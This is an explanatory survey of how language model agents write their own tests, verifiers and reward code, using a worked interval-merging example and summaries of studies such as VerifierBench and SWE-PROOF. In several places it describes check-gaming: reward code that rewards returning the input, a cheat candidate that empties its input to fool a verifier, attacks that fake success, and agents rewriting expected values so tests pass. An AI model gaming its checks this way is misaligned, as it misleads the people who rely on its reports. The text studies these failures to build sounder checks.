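# Language Model Agents That Write Their Own Evaluation Code

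## What a self-written check is and how it can be wrong

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it acts through tools such as a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and chooses its next action. At some point the agent has to judge whether its work is good enough, and very often it writes its own check to do so. For example, it may write a test for a bug fix, or write a list of criteria for a report and grade its draft against them. A self-written check is any test, program, list of criteria or scoring function that an agent writes to judge its own work or a step of it. The work being judged is called the candidate, and the statement of the task's requirements, as the agent received it, is called the specification.

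The practice is now common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of pull requests, the packages of changes that developers submit to a shared code base. Tests were included in 42.9% of pull requests where a coding agent had taken part and 40.0% of those where people had worked alone. These figures leave out tests discarded before submission. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found some kind of checking in 99.5% of the runs in which a command-line agent had reached a complete solution.

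### The loop and the four forms of check

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a coding agent, describes three phases that blend into one another: the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it may run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the suite again. The cycle ends when a stop condition is met. In the simplest loop in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, that condition is the model's own judgment that it has finished. If the user sets an explicit goal, a second model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to stop. The agent goes back to revise if a check fails and can stop if it passes, so whoever writes the check strongly influences what counts as finished. The tests already exist in the documentation's example, but the case is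 harder when the agent has to write them.

Take a small task. A function called `merge` receives a list of time intervals, each with a start and an end hour, and must return the busy periods, with overlapping intervals merged into one. An agent that has just written this function might check it with a single line of Python:

```python
assert merge([(9, 11), (10, 12), (14, 15)]) == [(9, 12), (14, 15)]
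```

The list in the brackets on the left is the input. The list on the right is the oracle, the part of a check that specifies the correct result. The comparison determines whether the check passes or fails. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, notes that the other parts of a test are usually easy to set up, while the oracle is difficult.

That line is a unit test, with one input and one expected output. A verifier is a broader check, a program that takes any candidate solution to the task and returns pass or fail. For `merge`, it could generate a thousand random lists, run the candidate on each, and confirm that each output covers exactly the same hours as its input and contains no overlapping periods. This doesn't require anyone to write an expected output for each list.

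Programs can't check some qualities, such as whether the function's documentation makes clear what happens to an empty list. A reader has to judge these, so an agent can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a model applies one by one. A rubric of yes-or-no items is called a checklist. The last kind of check is reward code, a program that scores behaviour with a number while a model is in training. For this task, reward code might compute the share of hours in the day that the output correctly marks as busy or free. A function that returned its input unchanged would get full marks from this sensible-looking code.

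### False acceptance and false rejection

The one-line test above can accept an incorrect candidate or reject a correct one. Suppose a candidate sorts the intervals by start time and, whenever two overlap, gives the merged period the end of the later-starting one. It returns the right list on the test's input, but on `[(9, 12), (10, 11)]` it returns `[(9, 11)]` and loses an hour. The test still passes this candidate, which is a false acceptance. Another candidate might merge everything properly but list the latest period first. The test would fail it, which is a false rejection because the specification doesn't require a particular order.

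Inside a loop these errors cost different things. A false acceptance ends the work with the fault still in it. A false rejection sends the agent back to alter something that was already right, and the alteration may well break it. Two rates keep the errors apart:

- True positive rate (TPR) = correct candidates accepted ÷ all correct candidates
- True negative rate (TNR) = incorrect candidates rejected ÷ all incorrect candidates

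Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates. It is useful when most candidates are wrong. For example, ten attempts at `merge` might include two correct ones, one that lists its periods earliest first and one that lists them latest first. Of the eight incorrect attempts, one has the lost-hour fault, one crashes on an empty list, and six fail on almost any input. The verifier's random lists are never empty in this example.

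| Check | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| The one-line test | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |
| The random-list verifier | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 100% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 90% |

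A check that rejects everything has a perfect true negative rate because it never accepts an incorrect candidate. Its plain accuracy, the share of all ten verdicts that are right, is also higher than the one-line test's, although its verdicts carry no information. Its balanced accuracy is the same as that of the check that accepts everything. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) rescale balanced accuracy to TPR + TNR − 100, so that both constant checks score 0 and a perfect check scores 100.

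An agent can't tell from either rate how likely a passing candidate is to be correct, though. The one-line test accepts three of the ten candidates, and two of those three are wrong. If a better programmer had written the candidates, most of those that passed the same test would be correct. The likelihood depends on what share of the candidates were correct to begin with, which the agent does not know.

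All these calculations also assume that someone knows which candidates are correct. Experiments usually establish this with hidden tests, which are trusted and never shown to the agent. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, use hidden tests to define an evaluation gap as the probability that a program passes the tests visible to its builder, minus the probability that it passes hidden tests derived from the same specification. A positive gap means that success on the visible tests overstates correctness.

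### The oracle problem

The specification doesn't define what `merge` should return for `[(9, 10), (10, 11)]`, two intervals that touch at ten o'clock. Whether they overlap depends on what the person who set the task had in mind. An agent can write an assertion that they merge or that they stay apart. Both assertions will run and look equally authoritative in the log.

Software testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of reliably judging whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal argue that the useful question about an oracle is what one would cite if someone challenged its verdict. An assertion may rest on a sentence in the specification, on the existing code, or only on what the model absorbed in training, and the syntax is identical in each case. An assertion based on the existing code will catch later changes but accept any bug already there. Just over half of the studies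 they reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Their ordering of sources is a conceptual claim about which verdicts one can defend. They offer no error rates for it, but it fits the touching intervals example well.

Running the code does not settle whether the test itself is right. When fixing a bug, programmers often write a test and confirm that it fails on the old code. *ExecCritic* (2026), which has one agent write tests for another's repairs, warns its test writer that such a failure is necessary but insufficient, because it proves only that the old code disagrees with the assertion, not that the bug report requires what the assertion checks. If the old `merge` correctly kept touching intervals separate, a test that expected them to be merged would also fail on it, and changing the code to pass that test would introduce a bug.

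The problem is worse when the same agent writes both the code and the test. An agent that misreads "overlapping" as including "touching" will write a function that merges touching intervals and a test that expects it to. The test passes even though both are wrong. Sion and April stress that a single misreading can cause this without any pressure to cheat. They distinguish this from two other problems. First, a test that ends the agent's loop when it passes works like a reward, and far more programs pass a finite set of tests than satisfy the specification. Second, even an agent that has read the specification perfectly tests only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change can break other behaviour unnoticed.

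Testers who lack an oracle can still catch some errors. They can assert a property that any right answer must have. They can also check a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between the results of two related runs. For example, shuffling the input list should not change the set of merged periods, and running `merge` on its own output should change nothing. Or they can run two independently written programs and investigate every disagreement. These methods take little effort and are often effective, but they can miss errors. A function that returns an empty list for every input satisfies both of these metamorphic relations.

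### Why judging is often easier than producing, and when it isn't

The case for letting agents check themselves rests on an intuition that recognising a good answer takes less ability than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples both for and against this intuition. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "generation–verification gap" for several phenomena. It separates the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it from the computational gap, where solving a problem takes more steps than checking a solution.

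Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define generation and verification in computational terms in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of correct answers to a question and S the set of all possible responses. Generating means outputting one member of A, and verifying means deciding whether any given response belongs to A. If A has a single member, verifying is the easier task, because a perfect generator can verify any response by comparing it with its own answer. A perfect verifier that has to find the answer by guessing needs |S|/|A| tries on average, a number that can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

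As A grows, producing takes fewer guesses and so gets easier, but judging may not. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to trace. It is easy to produce two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether any two given graphs differ in structure is a hard computational problem. In an extreme case from the theory of computation, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no program can decide for every program whether it halts. A large A does not make judging hard by itself. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but dividing a number by two is enough to check whether it is odd.

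Measurements on language models are mixed too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers difficult mathematics, three models judged the steps of their own solutions. Except on a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that approved all its own steps would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right. Chandak and colleagues found that models' solving and judging abilities were close on two popular benchmarks, under a stricter rule that gave credit only if the model accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Access to an oracle, in this case the reference answer, made a great difference. On a set of mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek v3 agreed with the true grades at 0.72 (where 1 is perfect agreement) when it judged answers unaided, and at 0.98 when it could compare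 them with the reference answer. A model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 with the same help.

An agent that writes its own check usually has no reference answer. The check is also harder to write than the solution, because a solver needs only one valid answer while a verifier, as Yin and colleagues put it, must accept all of them. For example, `merge` may sort the periods in any order, so whoever writes its verifier has to foresee that another implementation will sort them differently.

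### Checks as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a bad check can spoil the model itself rather than a single piece of work. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. Researchers call the model's way of choosing actions its policy. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy listed what the method needs from a task: it must be possible to start a new attempt, to make a great many attempts, and to reward each one automatically. The automated reward is a check, and Wei accordingly treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. The scores are the training procedure's only information about the task, so if the reward code for `merge` gives full marks to a function that returns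 its input, training will push the model towards that function as readily as towards a correct one.

*CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had one model write both a batch of programs and the tests that helped select among them. Later systems also used evaluations to revise the model's answers. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it until it meets some condition, using three prompts and no training. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third role that turns the evaluator's score into written advice for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the evaluator ran unit tests that the model had written itself. The system solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises, compared with a previous best of 80%. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023)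 had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots and compared the rewards using a fitness function, an external measure of task success that the model did not write.

An agent working on an ordinary task tends to lack that outer measure, which raises two questions. The first is how agents bias the checks they write for themselves, whether through a shared misreading, a convenient choice of inputs, or training that rewarded passing. The second is how to train the evaluator. If its reward rises whenever the generator (the model that produces the candidates) passes, its best policy is to accept everything, and if it is rewarded only for finding faults, it can reject everything. A separate objective rewards the evaluator for correct judgments, whether they accept or reject, but does training on it make the evaluator's verdicts follow the quality of the work?

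## Writing tests for a step without copying the work's mistakes

An agent rarely does a whole task in one piece. If a user wants a tool that finds free meeting times, the agent might write code that reads the calendars, then `merge`, then code that looks for gaps between the busy periods. A mistake in `merge` would appear two steps later as an odd meeting time, if it appeared at all, so it makes sense to test the step on its own. A workable procedure has five parts:

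1. Choose the boundary of the step, a point where the agent can observe a result and the specification constrains it.
2. List what the specification requires at that point, in its original wording.
3. Decide, for each requirement, where the expected result will come from.
4. Write the check, preferably before the code for the step exists.
5. Freeze the check before running it on the candidate.

For `merge`, the boundary is the returned list. A test that inspected the function's intermediate periods would tie the agent to one implementation. A test of the final meeting time would also depend on two other pieces of code.

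Freezing the tests matters because a failed assertion is ambiguous. The fault may lie in the test, the code, the environment or the reading of the requirement, as Liang, Gan and colleagues note in *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026). An agent can always make the test pass by replacing the expected value with whatever the code returned, but this hides the violation. After freezing, the agent may still repair a broken import, but it should change an expected result only if it can cite a sentence in the specification that the old result contradicts.

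### One test for each requirement

Listing the requirements helps most when they include something the agent would otherwise forget. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude models write small Python functions from short descriptions that left out some edge cases. One of these models then wrote all the tests, always the same number per function, without seeing the code. In the main experiment, 30 of the 48 functions were faulty. Tests based on the short description, with an instruction to cover invalid and boundary inputs, caught 18 of them. Tests based on a full list of rules, one test per rule, caught all 30. Tests based on the same rules written as a single paragraph caught 27. When the model was asked to plan its cases but wasn't given the rules, its tests caught only 2.

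The content of the rules therefore mattered much more than their format. The result applies only partly to an agent working alone, because the rules contained facts missing from the short description. When models wrote their own rules from the description, they mostly restated the ordinary case and got only part of the benefit. Listing rules can keep an agent from overlooking a requirement in the description, but it can't fill in requirements that nobody wrote down.

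The test for each requirement also needs an input that would reveal a violation. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's functions split a list into chunks, with a rule that the chunk size must be at least 1. The test used a size of 0, which already raised an error in the faulty function, so it missed the fault at −1.

### How code and test come to agree on a mistake

Suppose the specification of `merge` now includes a sentence that settles the question of touching intervals: "Each interval includes both its start and its end." The intervals 9–10 and 10–11 then share ten o'clock, so they overlap, and `merge` should return 9–11. An agent might read this sentence and still think of overlapping in the everyday sense of sharing some stretch of time. It writes:

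```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The mistake is the `<` in the fourth line, which should be `<=`. The agent is careful and knows that touching intervals are a boundary case, so it adds a test for them:

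```python
assert sorted(merge([(9, 10), (10, 11)])) == [(9, 10), (10, 11)]
```

The test passes, so someone reading the log may think the agent has handled the boundary case. This is worse than having no test, because if someone later corrects `<` to `<=`, the test will fail and the correction will look like a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measures this danger with 60,780 artificial faults in 145 pull requests. The generated tests enforced between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults and revealed only 2.4% to 4.8%.

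Running the code can't expose a misreading of the task if the code also produces the expected result. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". They then had the model write tasks, each with a program whose output served as the answer key. In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks they could check. They acknowledge that this is nearly true by construction, since the program came from the same reading as the task.

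When Chauhan and colleagues asked for certain missing cases, the model often altered the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". Any second program written from that text would contain the same mistake. This is a good reason to copy requirements word for word in step 2. If the agent's list for `merge` contains "touching intervals stay separate" instead of the original sentence, every later check will be based on the wrong requirement.

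### Writing the tests before the code

An agent may misread the specification when it writes a test, or it may copy the expected result from code that already contains a misreading. Writing the test before the code prevents only the copying.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much difference this makes. They used HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three collections of Python tasks with trusted solutions and tests. They had models write ten solutions for each task and kept those that returned a wrong output on at least one trusted test, discarding those that failed by crashing. They also discarded any program that failed more than half of the trusted tests, because its fault would be too easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

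Five models wrote tests for these faulty programs: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They could revise a test only if it didn't compile, so they couldn't change a failing assertion to make the code pass. A test suite detected a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the trusted solution.

The main comparison simulated two workflows. In one, the user asked for tests after the conversation had presented the task and a faulty program as the model's own answer. In the other, the model was given only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

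Having the description alongside the code hardly helped. In a separate comparison, adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average, and removing the description as well lowered it by only another 1.9. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting strategies that might have made the models more careful:

- In summarisation, the model first described the code in words and then wrote tests.
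- In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned about the expected behaviour and the relevant scenarios before writing tests.
- In chain-of-verification prompting, it drafted tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them.

With the code in view, all three detected fewer faults than plain prompting from the description alone, by 13 to 16 points on average.

The number of tests doesn't explain the gap. Chain-of-verification prompting led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write almost twice as many tests as it wrote from the description, yet they caught fewer faults. Coverage doesn't explain the gap either, since the tests executed a similar share of code lines whether or not the model was shown the code. The advantage also didn't depend on a detailed description. On MBPP, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions still beat tests written from the original descriptions plus the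 code by more than 10 points.

The most informative control measures separately whether tests reach a fault and whether they recognise it. Suites written from the description alone were often less likely to reach faulty behaviour than the others, but they detected more faults. Tests written with the code in view apparently triggered the wrong behaviour and then asserted that it was right. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues didn't grade the assertions directly, but it suggests that agents that must write tests late can use the code to find interesting inputs, as long as they work out the expected results from the specification.

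Writing tests first is clearly worth doing, since it takes almost no extra effort and caught nearly twice as many faults. But the independent tests still missed three faults out of four, so passing them is weak evidence that a program is correct. Some misses must come from inputs the model never tried, and others from misreadings it made without seeing the code. This is not a general miss rate, because the experiment was weighted toward faults that are hard to find and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. The experiment also included only faulty programs, so it can't show how often independent tests reject correct ones.

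An agent that maintains old software may have no description of the software apart from its code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied this situation with 318 Java methods involved in real bugs. When eleven models wrote tests from the buggy code, 3.84% of the tests asserted the buggy behavior and 2.98% exposed the bug. When they wrote tests from the corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misleading tests from buggy code, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer for this task.

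Zhao and colleagues partly remedied this by having the model describe what the method was supposed to do and then write tests from the description, with the code removed. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share that treated the buggy behavior as correct fell to 2.69%. When the model was shown the description alongside the code, the share that treated the buggy behavior as correct was almost unchanged, at 3.80%. Liang and colleagues caution that a description derived from buggy code is still derived from the implementation, even if the test writer never sees the code.

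### Where the expected result comes from

Writing tests first doesn't correct the agent's own misreadings, so the choice in step 3 matters a lot. The table compares different sources on the faulty `merge` above, assuming the agent still believes touching intervals don't overlap.

| Source of the expected result | Check on `merge` | Does it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the specification | 9–10 and 10–11 give 9–11 | Yes, if the specification includes this case |
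| Example the agent makes up | 9–10 and 10–11 stay separate | No |
| Property of every output | No two periods overlap | No, because the agent tests for overlap with the same `<` |
| Slow reference implementation | Mark each hour busy or free, then read off the busy stretches | Yes |
| Relation between outputs | Shuffling the input changes nothing | No |
| Relation between outputs | Splitting 9–11 into 9–10 and 10–11 changes nothing | Yes |
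| Formal specification | Each period ends before the next one starts | Only if "before" excludes the same moment |

Worked examples from the person who set the task are the strongest source, but there are usually few of them, so agents add their own. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how misleading these added examples can be on 200 problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder. When a model made up both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed at a rate up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the model generated random inputs and a trusted solution supplied the outputs, the rate was at most 5% higher. The inputs also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invented outputs, but it suggests they are the larger problem.

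Self-made cases were somewhat useful in this experiment, since the models' solutions failed some of them, but models sometimes passed their own cases on problems they had failed to solve entirely. Taking a vote among several attempts may not help much, because the models' wrong solutions tended to fail in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues compared which official tests each wrong solution passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means an identical pattern, while solutions by human contestants varied more.

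Tests that check properties don't require predicting exact outputs, and models seem fairly good at judging properties. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), verification was accurate 87.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% for writing the code. The approach also works on large programs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran two systems on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 that weren't duplicates.

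However, a property will be wrong if the agent misunderstands the requirement. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, property tests written from the short description caught 28 of the 30 faulty functions, but some also rejected a correct one because they required the Roman numeral "IIII" to raise an error, which the specification didn't. The choice of random inputs can matter as much as the property. A generator for `merge` that draws whole hours will constantly produce touching intervals, but one that draws times with many decimal places will almost never produce them, and then even a correct property will miss the mistake.

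A slow reference implementation solves the same problem by a method so simple that it is hard to get wrong. Speed doesn't matter, because it runs only on small test inputs. For intervals with whole hours in a single day, it could look like this:

```python
def slow_merge(intervals):
    periods, start = [], None
    for hour in range(25):
        busy = any(s <= hour < e for s, e in intervals)
        if busy and start is None:
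            start = hour
        elif not busy and start is not None:
            periods.append((start, hour))
            start = None
    return periods
```

This function never compares one interval with another, so the agent's belief about overlapping can't affect it. Given 9–10 and 10–11, it finds that the hours starting at nine and ten are both busy and returns 9–11, while the faulty `merge` returns two periods. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, but it gives the agent a specific question to check against the specification. If the agent had instead written a slow version that compared every pair of intervals using `<`, the two programs would have agreed. Writing the same method twice therefore offers much less protection than using a different one. Writing the second program in a fresh context or with another model also helps make it independent.

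Relations between outputs work similarly. Splitting a busy period in two shouldn't change when someone is busy, and checking this relation exposes the mistake without anyone working out the right output. Liang and colleagues point out that the conditions under which a relation holds are part of its meaning. If the specification had required touching intervals to stay separate, the splitting relation would have been false. An agent that misreads the specification this way might reject the relation for that reason. It might also write the relation down without thinking about touching intervals, and the failure would then help reveal the misreading.

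### When the agent proves its code against its own specification

A formal specification states in logic what every permitted output must satisfy. A proof tool can then show that the code meets the specification on every input, which no set of tests can do. But the proof doesn't protect against a misreading of the task. An agent could specify that each period `merge` returns must end no later than the next one begins, and the faulty code would satisfy this.

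In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this approach helps agents on real software. They built a correct formal specification for each of 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported problems in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues under several conditions, with three different proof systems.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
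|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A proof tool, and its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the required change | 88.2% |
| A proof tool, and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The agent gained essentially nothing from writing and proving its own specification. Being given a correct specification added about ten points, of which roughly three could come from revealing where to make the change. For a few issues, the supplied specification also contained slightly more information than the issue, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated.

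A correct specification in structured English, without a proof, raised the resolution rate to 97.8%, so proofs were not the main reason for the gain on these tests. Under stricter scoring, 93.6–95.0% of attempts with formal specifications succeeded, compared with 80.0% of those with structured English. This comparison is less direct because the formal attempts needed a proof, while model-based auditors searched the English ones for inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the known fix.

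Ma and colleagues had the agent write specifications alone, then gave them to a panel of three model-based auditors to find out what was wrong with them. Only 56% passed. The most common failure, found in 42.5% of specifications, was constraining only part of the required behaviour, while 13.1% included a requirement that the intended behaviour would violate. The agent seldom excluded legitimate inputs or wrote a specification so weak that the original buggy code satisfied it.

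In the runs where the agent also wrote a patch, its specification failed the audit 92% of the time when the patch failed and 51% of the time when the patch succeeded. This is only a correlation, and an issue that is hard to understand could cause both failures. The 51% figure also means that the agent often fixed an issue correctly but described the fix badly.

In one of the issues, the agent proved that a wrong patch met its specification. A date field in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The agent extended an existing error handler to cover this case. Its specification divided dates into accepted and rejected ones, and required every rejected date to reach the handler. The proof succeeded on the first attempt. But the hidden tests required the field to return "0-0-0", and the agent's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The specification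 didn't mention the returned text, so the right and wrong patches both satisfied it. In the same run, 69 of the 500 attempts ended with a successful proof and an unresolved issue.

The agent had printed the wrong text while testing and taken it as evidence that the crash was gone. The parts of the issue that Ma and colleagues reproduce describe the crash but not the text that should appear instead, so the agent may have had little information about the correct text. But if it had listed what the field must return for a rejected date, as in step 2, it would at least have noticed that it was guessing.

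## Testing the check before relying on it

A check can contain bugs like any other program. To find them, an agent can run the check on candidates that it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose it has written this verifier for `merge`, where `random_lists` holds a thousand random inputs and `hours` returns the set of hours that a list of intervals covers:

```python
def verify(candidate):
    for intervals in random_lists:
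        result = candidate(intervals)
        ordered = sorted(result)
        if result != ordered:
            return "FAIL"
        if any(a[1] >= b[0] for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:])):
            return "FAIL"
        if hours(result) != hours(intervals):
            return "FAIL"
    return "PASS"
```

The three conditions are that the periods come in order, that no two overlap or touch, and that they cover the same hours as the input. Running five candidates, each on fresh copies of the lists, is enough to find two faults.

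| Candidate | Right verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be correct: merges everything, earliest period first | PASS | PASS |
| Different but valid: same periods, latest first | PASS | FAIL |
| Near miss: uses `<` where it should use `<=` | FAIL | FAIL |
| No work: returns its input unchanged | FAIL | FAIL |
| Cheat: empties the list it received and returns an empty list | FAIL | PASS |

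The specification allows any order, so the first condition has no basis. The cheat succeeds because the verifier reads the input again after the candidate has run. By then both lists are empty, so they cover the same hours. The agent can fix both faults by deleting the first condition and giving the candidate a copy of each list.

Each run should also start from a reset state. Otherwise, once the cheat has emptied the thousand stored lists, the verifier will accept the next candidate too, even one that does no work. GPT-6-astra had a similar problem when it wrote a verifier for a task that involved sending a film recommendation. The verifier accepted a correct recommendation and then an incorrect one. The agent noticed that state persisted between runs and added a reset, after which the verifier rejected the incorrect recommendation.

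If a correct solution is a series of actions, a short script can produce most of these cases. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) created near misses by removing one step or moving one argument to a neighbouring value, and valid alternatives by adding something harmless, such as an extra read-only query. It used these cases to test the official verifiers of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On 89 tasks, the verifier judged every case correctly. On 33, it accepted at least one near miss, and rejected only 53% of the near misses on average. On 23 others, it gave full marks for doing nothing, because the correct solution left the database unchanged and the verifier checked only the database.

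The hard part is getting a correct solution. An agent may have only its own attempt, which can contain the same mistakes as the verifier. Whoever sets the task can do better by following *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction, such as the method to use, and confirming that a well-guided agent can produce an answer the verifier accepts.

### Changing one condition at a time

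In mutation testing, a tester makes a small change to a program and sees whether any test fails. An agent can do the same to a verifier by deleting or altering one condition and rerunning the known candidates. If no verdict changes, none of the candidates tests that condition. Without the latest-first candidate in the table, for example, deleting the first condition would have changed no verdict. When no verdict changes, the agent should write a candidate that violates only the untested condition, then look for the sentence in the specification that forbids it.

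Testers more often mutate the code under test. Sion and April call this a stronger criterion than coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Coverage is a weak guide to how many faults the tests detect. But mutating the code can badly mislead an agent whose code is already wrong. A typical mutation would change `<` to `<=` in the faulty `merge`, which makes the program correct. The agent's mistaken test for touching intervals would then get credit for rejecting the correct program.

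*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java code. Mutation scores were informative for comparing models if the code could be assumed correct. They didn't apply if the code might contain the bug that the tests were meant to find, because the method starts with only passing tests, which excludes any that expose the bug. An agent that has just written some code should therefore mutate the check itself, or a solution from a trusted source.

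### VerifierBench

VerifierBench, published by Yin and colleagues in October 2026, measures how well agents write verifiers. For each of 222 tasks, an agent received the instruction and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a verifier. Yin and colleagues then froze the verifier and ran it on hidden cases, 4,993 in total:

- 222 reference solutions.
- 1,344 valid variants, of which 840 changed only the presentation and 504 used a different implementation or route.
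- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work, missing steps, slightly wrong values and harmful side effects.
- 798 attacks, which exploited gaps in the checking, faked signs of success or interfered with the verifier.

The tasks came from existing benchmarks, whose verifiers can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues therefore audited these verifiers and their own cases with six checks:

1. Replay: the original verifier's verdict on each case must match the label that the case received when they built it.
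2. Repeatability: running the verifier again from the same reset state must give the same verdict.
3. Provenance: each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact case and verifier version that produced it.
4. Consistency: two cases that give the verifier identical information can't have opposite labels.
5. Trivial baselines: the cases must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
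6. Mutation testing: for each deliberate change to the verifier, at least one case must receive a different verdict.

The audit removed 45 of the 267 initial tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of them, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Of the other two, one had a verifier that treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page was safe, and the other had a verifier that gave inconsistent verdicts. Five more tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for default arguments. In the last three, a parsing error could leave an empty test report, which received full credit, so a patch that did nothing passed. In the tasks that remained after the audit, the cases detected all 1,410 mutations. This doesn't prove that every label is right, because a label and the original verifier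 could both be based on the same misreading.

Nineteen models wrote verifiers in the same harness, the program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. Balanced accuracy, rescaled so that always giving the same verdict scores 0 and perfect verdicts score 100, ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 across the models. True positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%.

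| Model | TPR | Attacks accepted | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 7.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 13.5% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 13.4% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 0.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 3.7% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones. The difference was largest on the 80 tasks where the verifier had to judge actions or their effect on an environment, such as a shop's database. On those tasks, the models accepted an average of 27.7% of correct solutions, compared with 40.2% for code changes and 79.2% for tasks that only required the right function calls. A low rate of accepted attacks can therefore be misleading, because a verifier may also reject most correct solutions. On the database-like tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted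 none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

### Verifiers that reject everything

In the records of nine models, verifiers that returned FAIL on every case for their task, right or wrong, accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-6-astra separately under four conditions, and each time 68 to 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected every case. Each of these verifiers raises the model's average true negative rate but adds nothing to its score.

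In one example, the task was to submit a credit-card application for a bank customer and record why the customer had wanted to close an account. To catch unrelated changes to the customer's records, GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools that rejected any solution using another tool. The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the query changes nothing and was in the task's public tool list. All nine correct solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", without replaying any of them.

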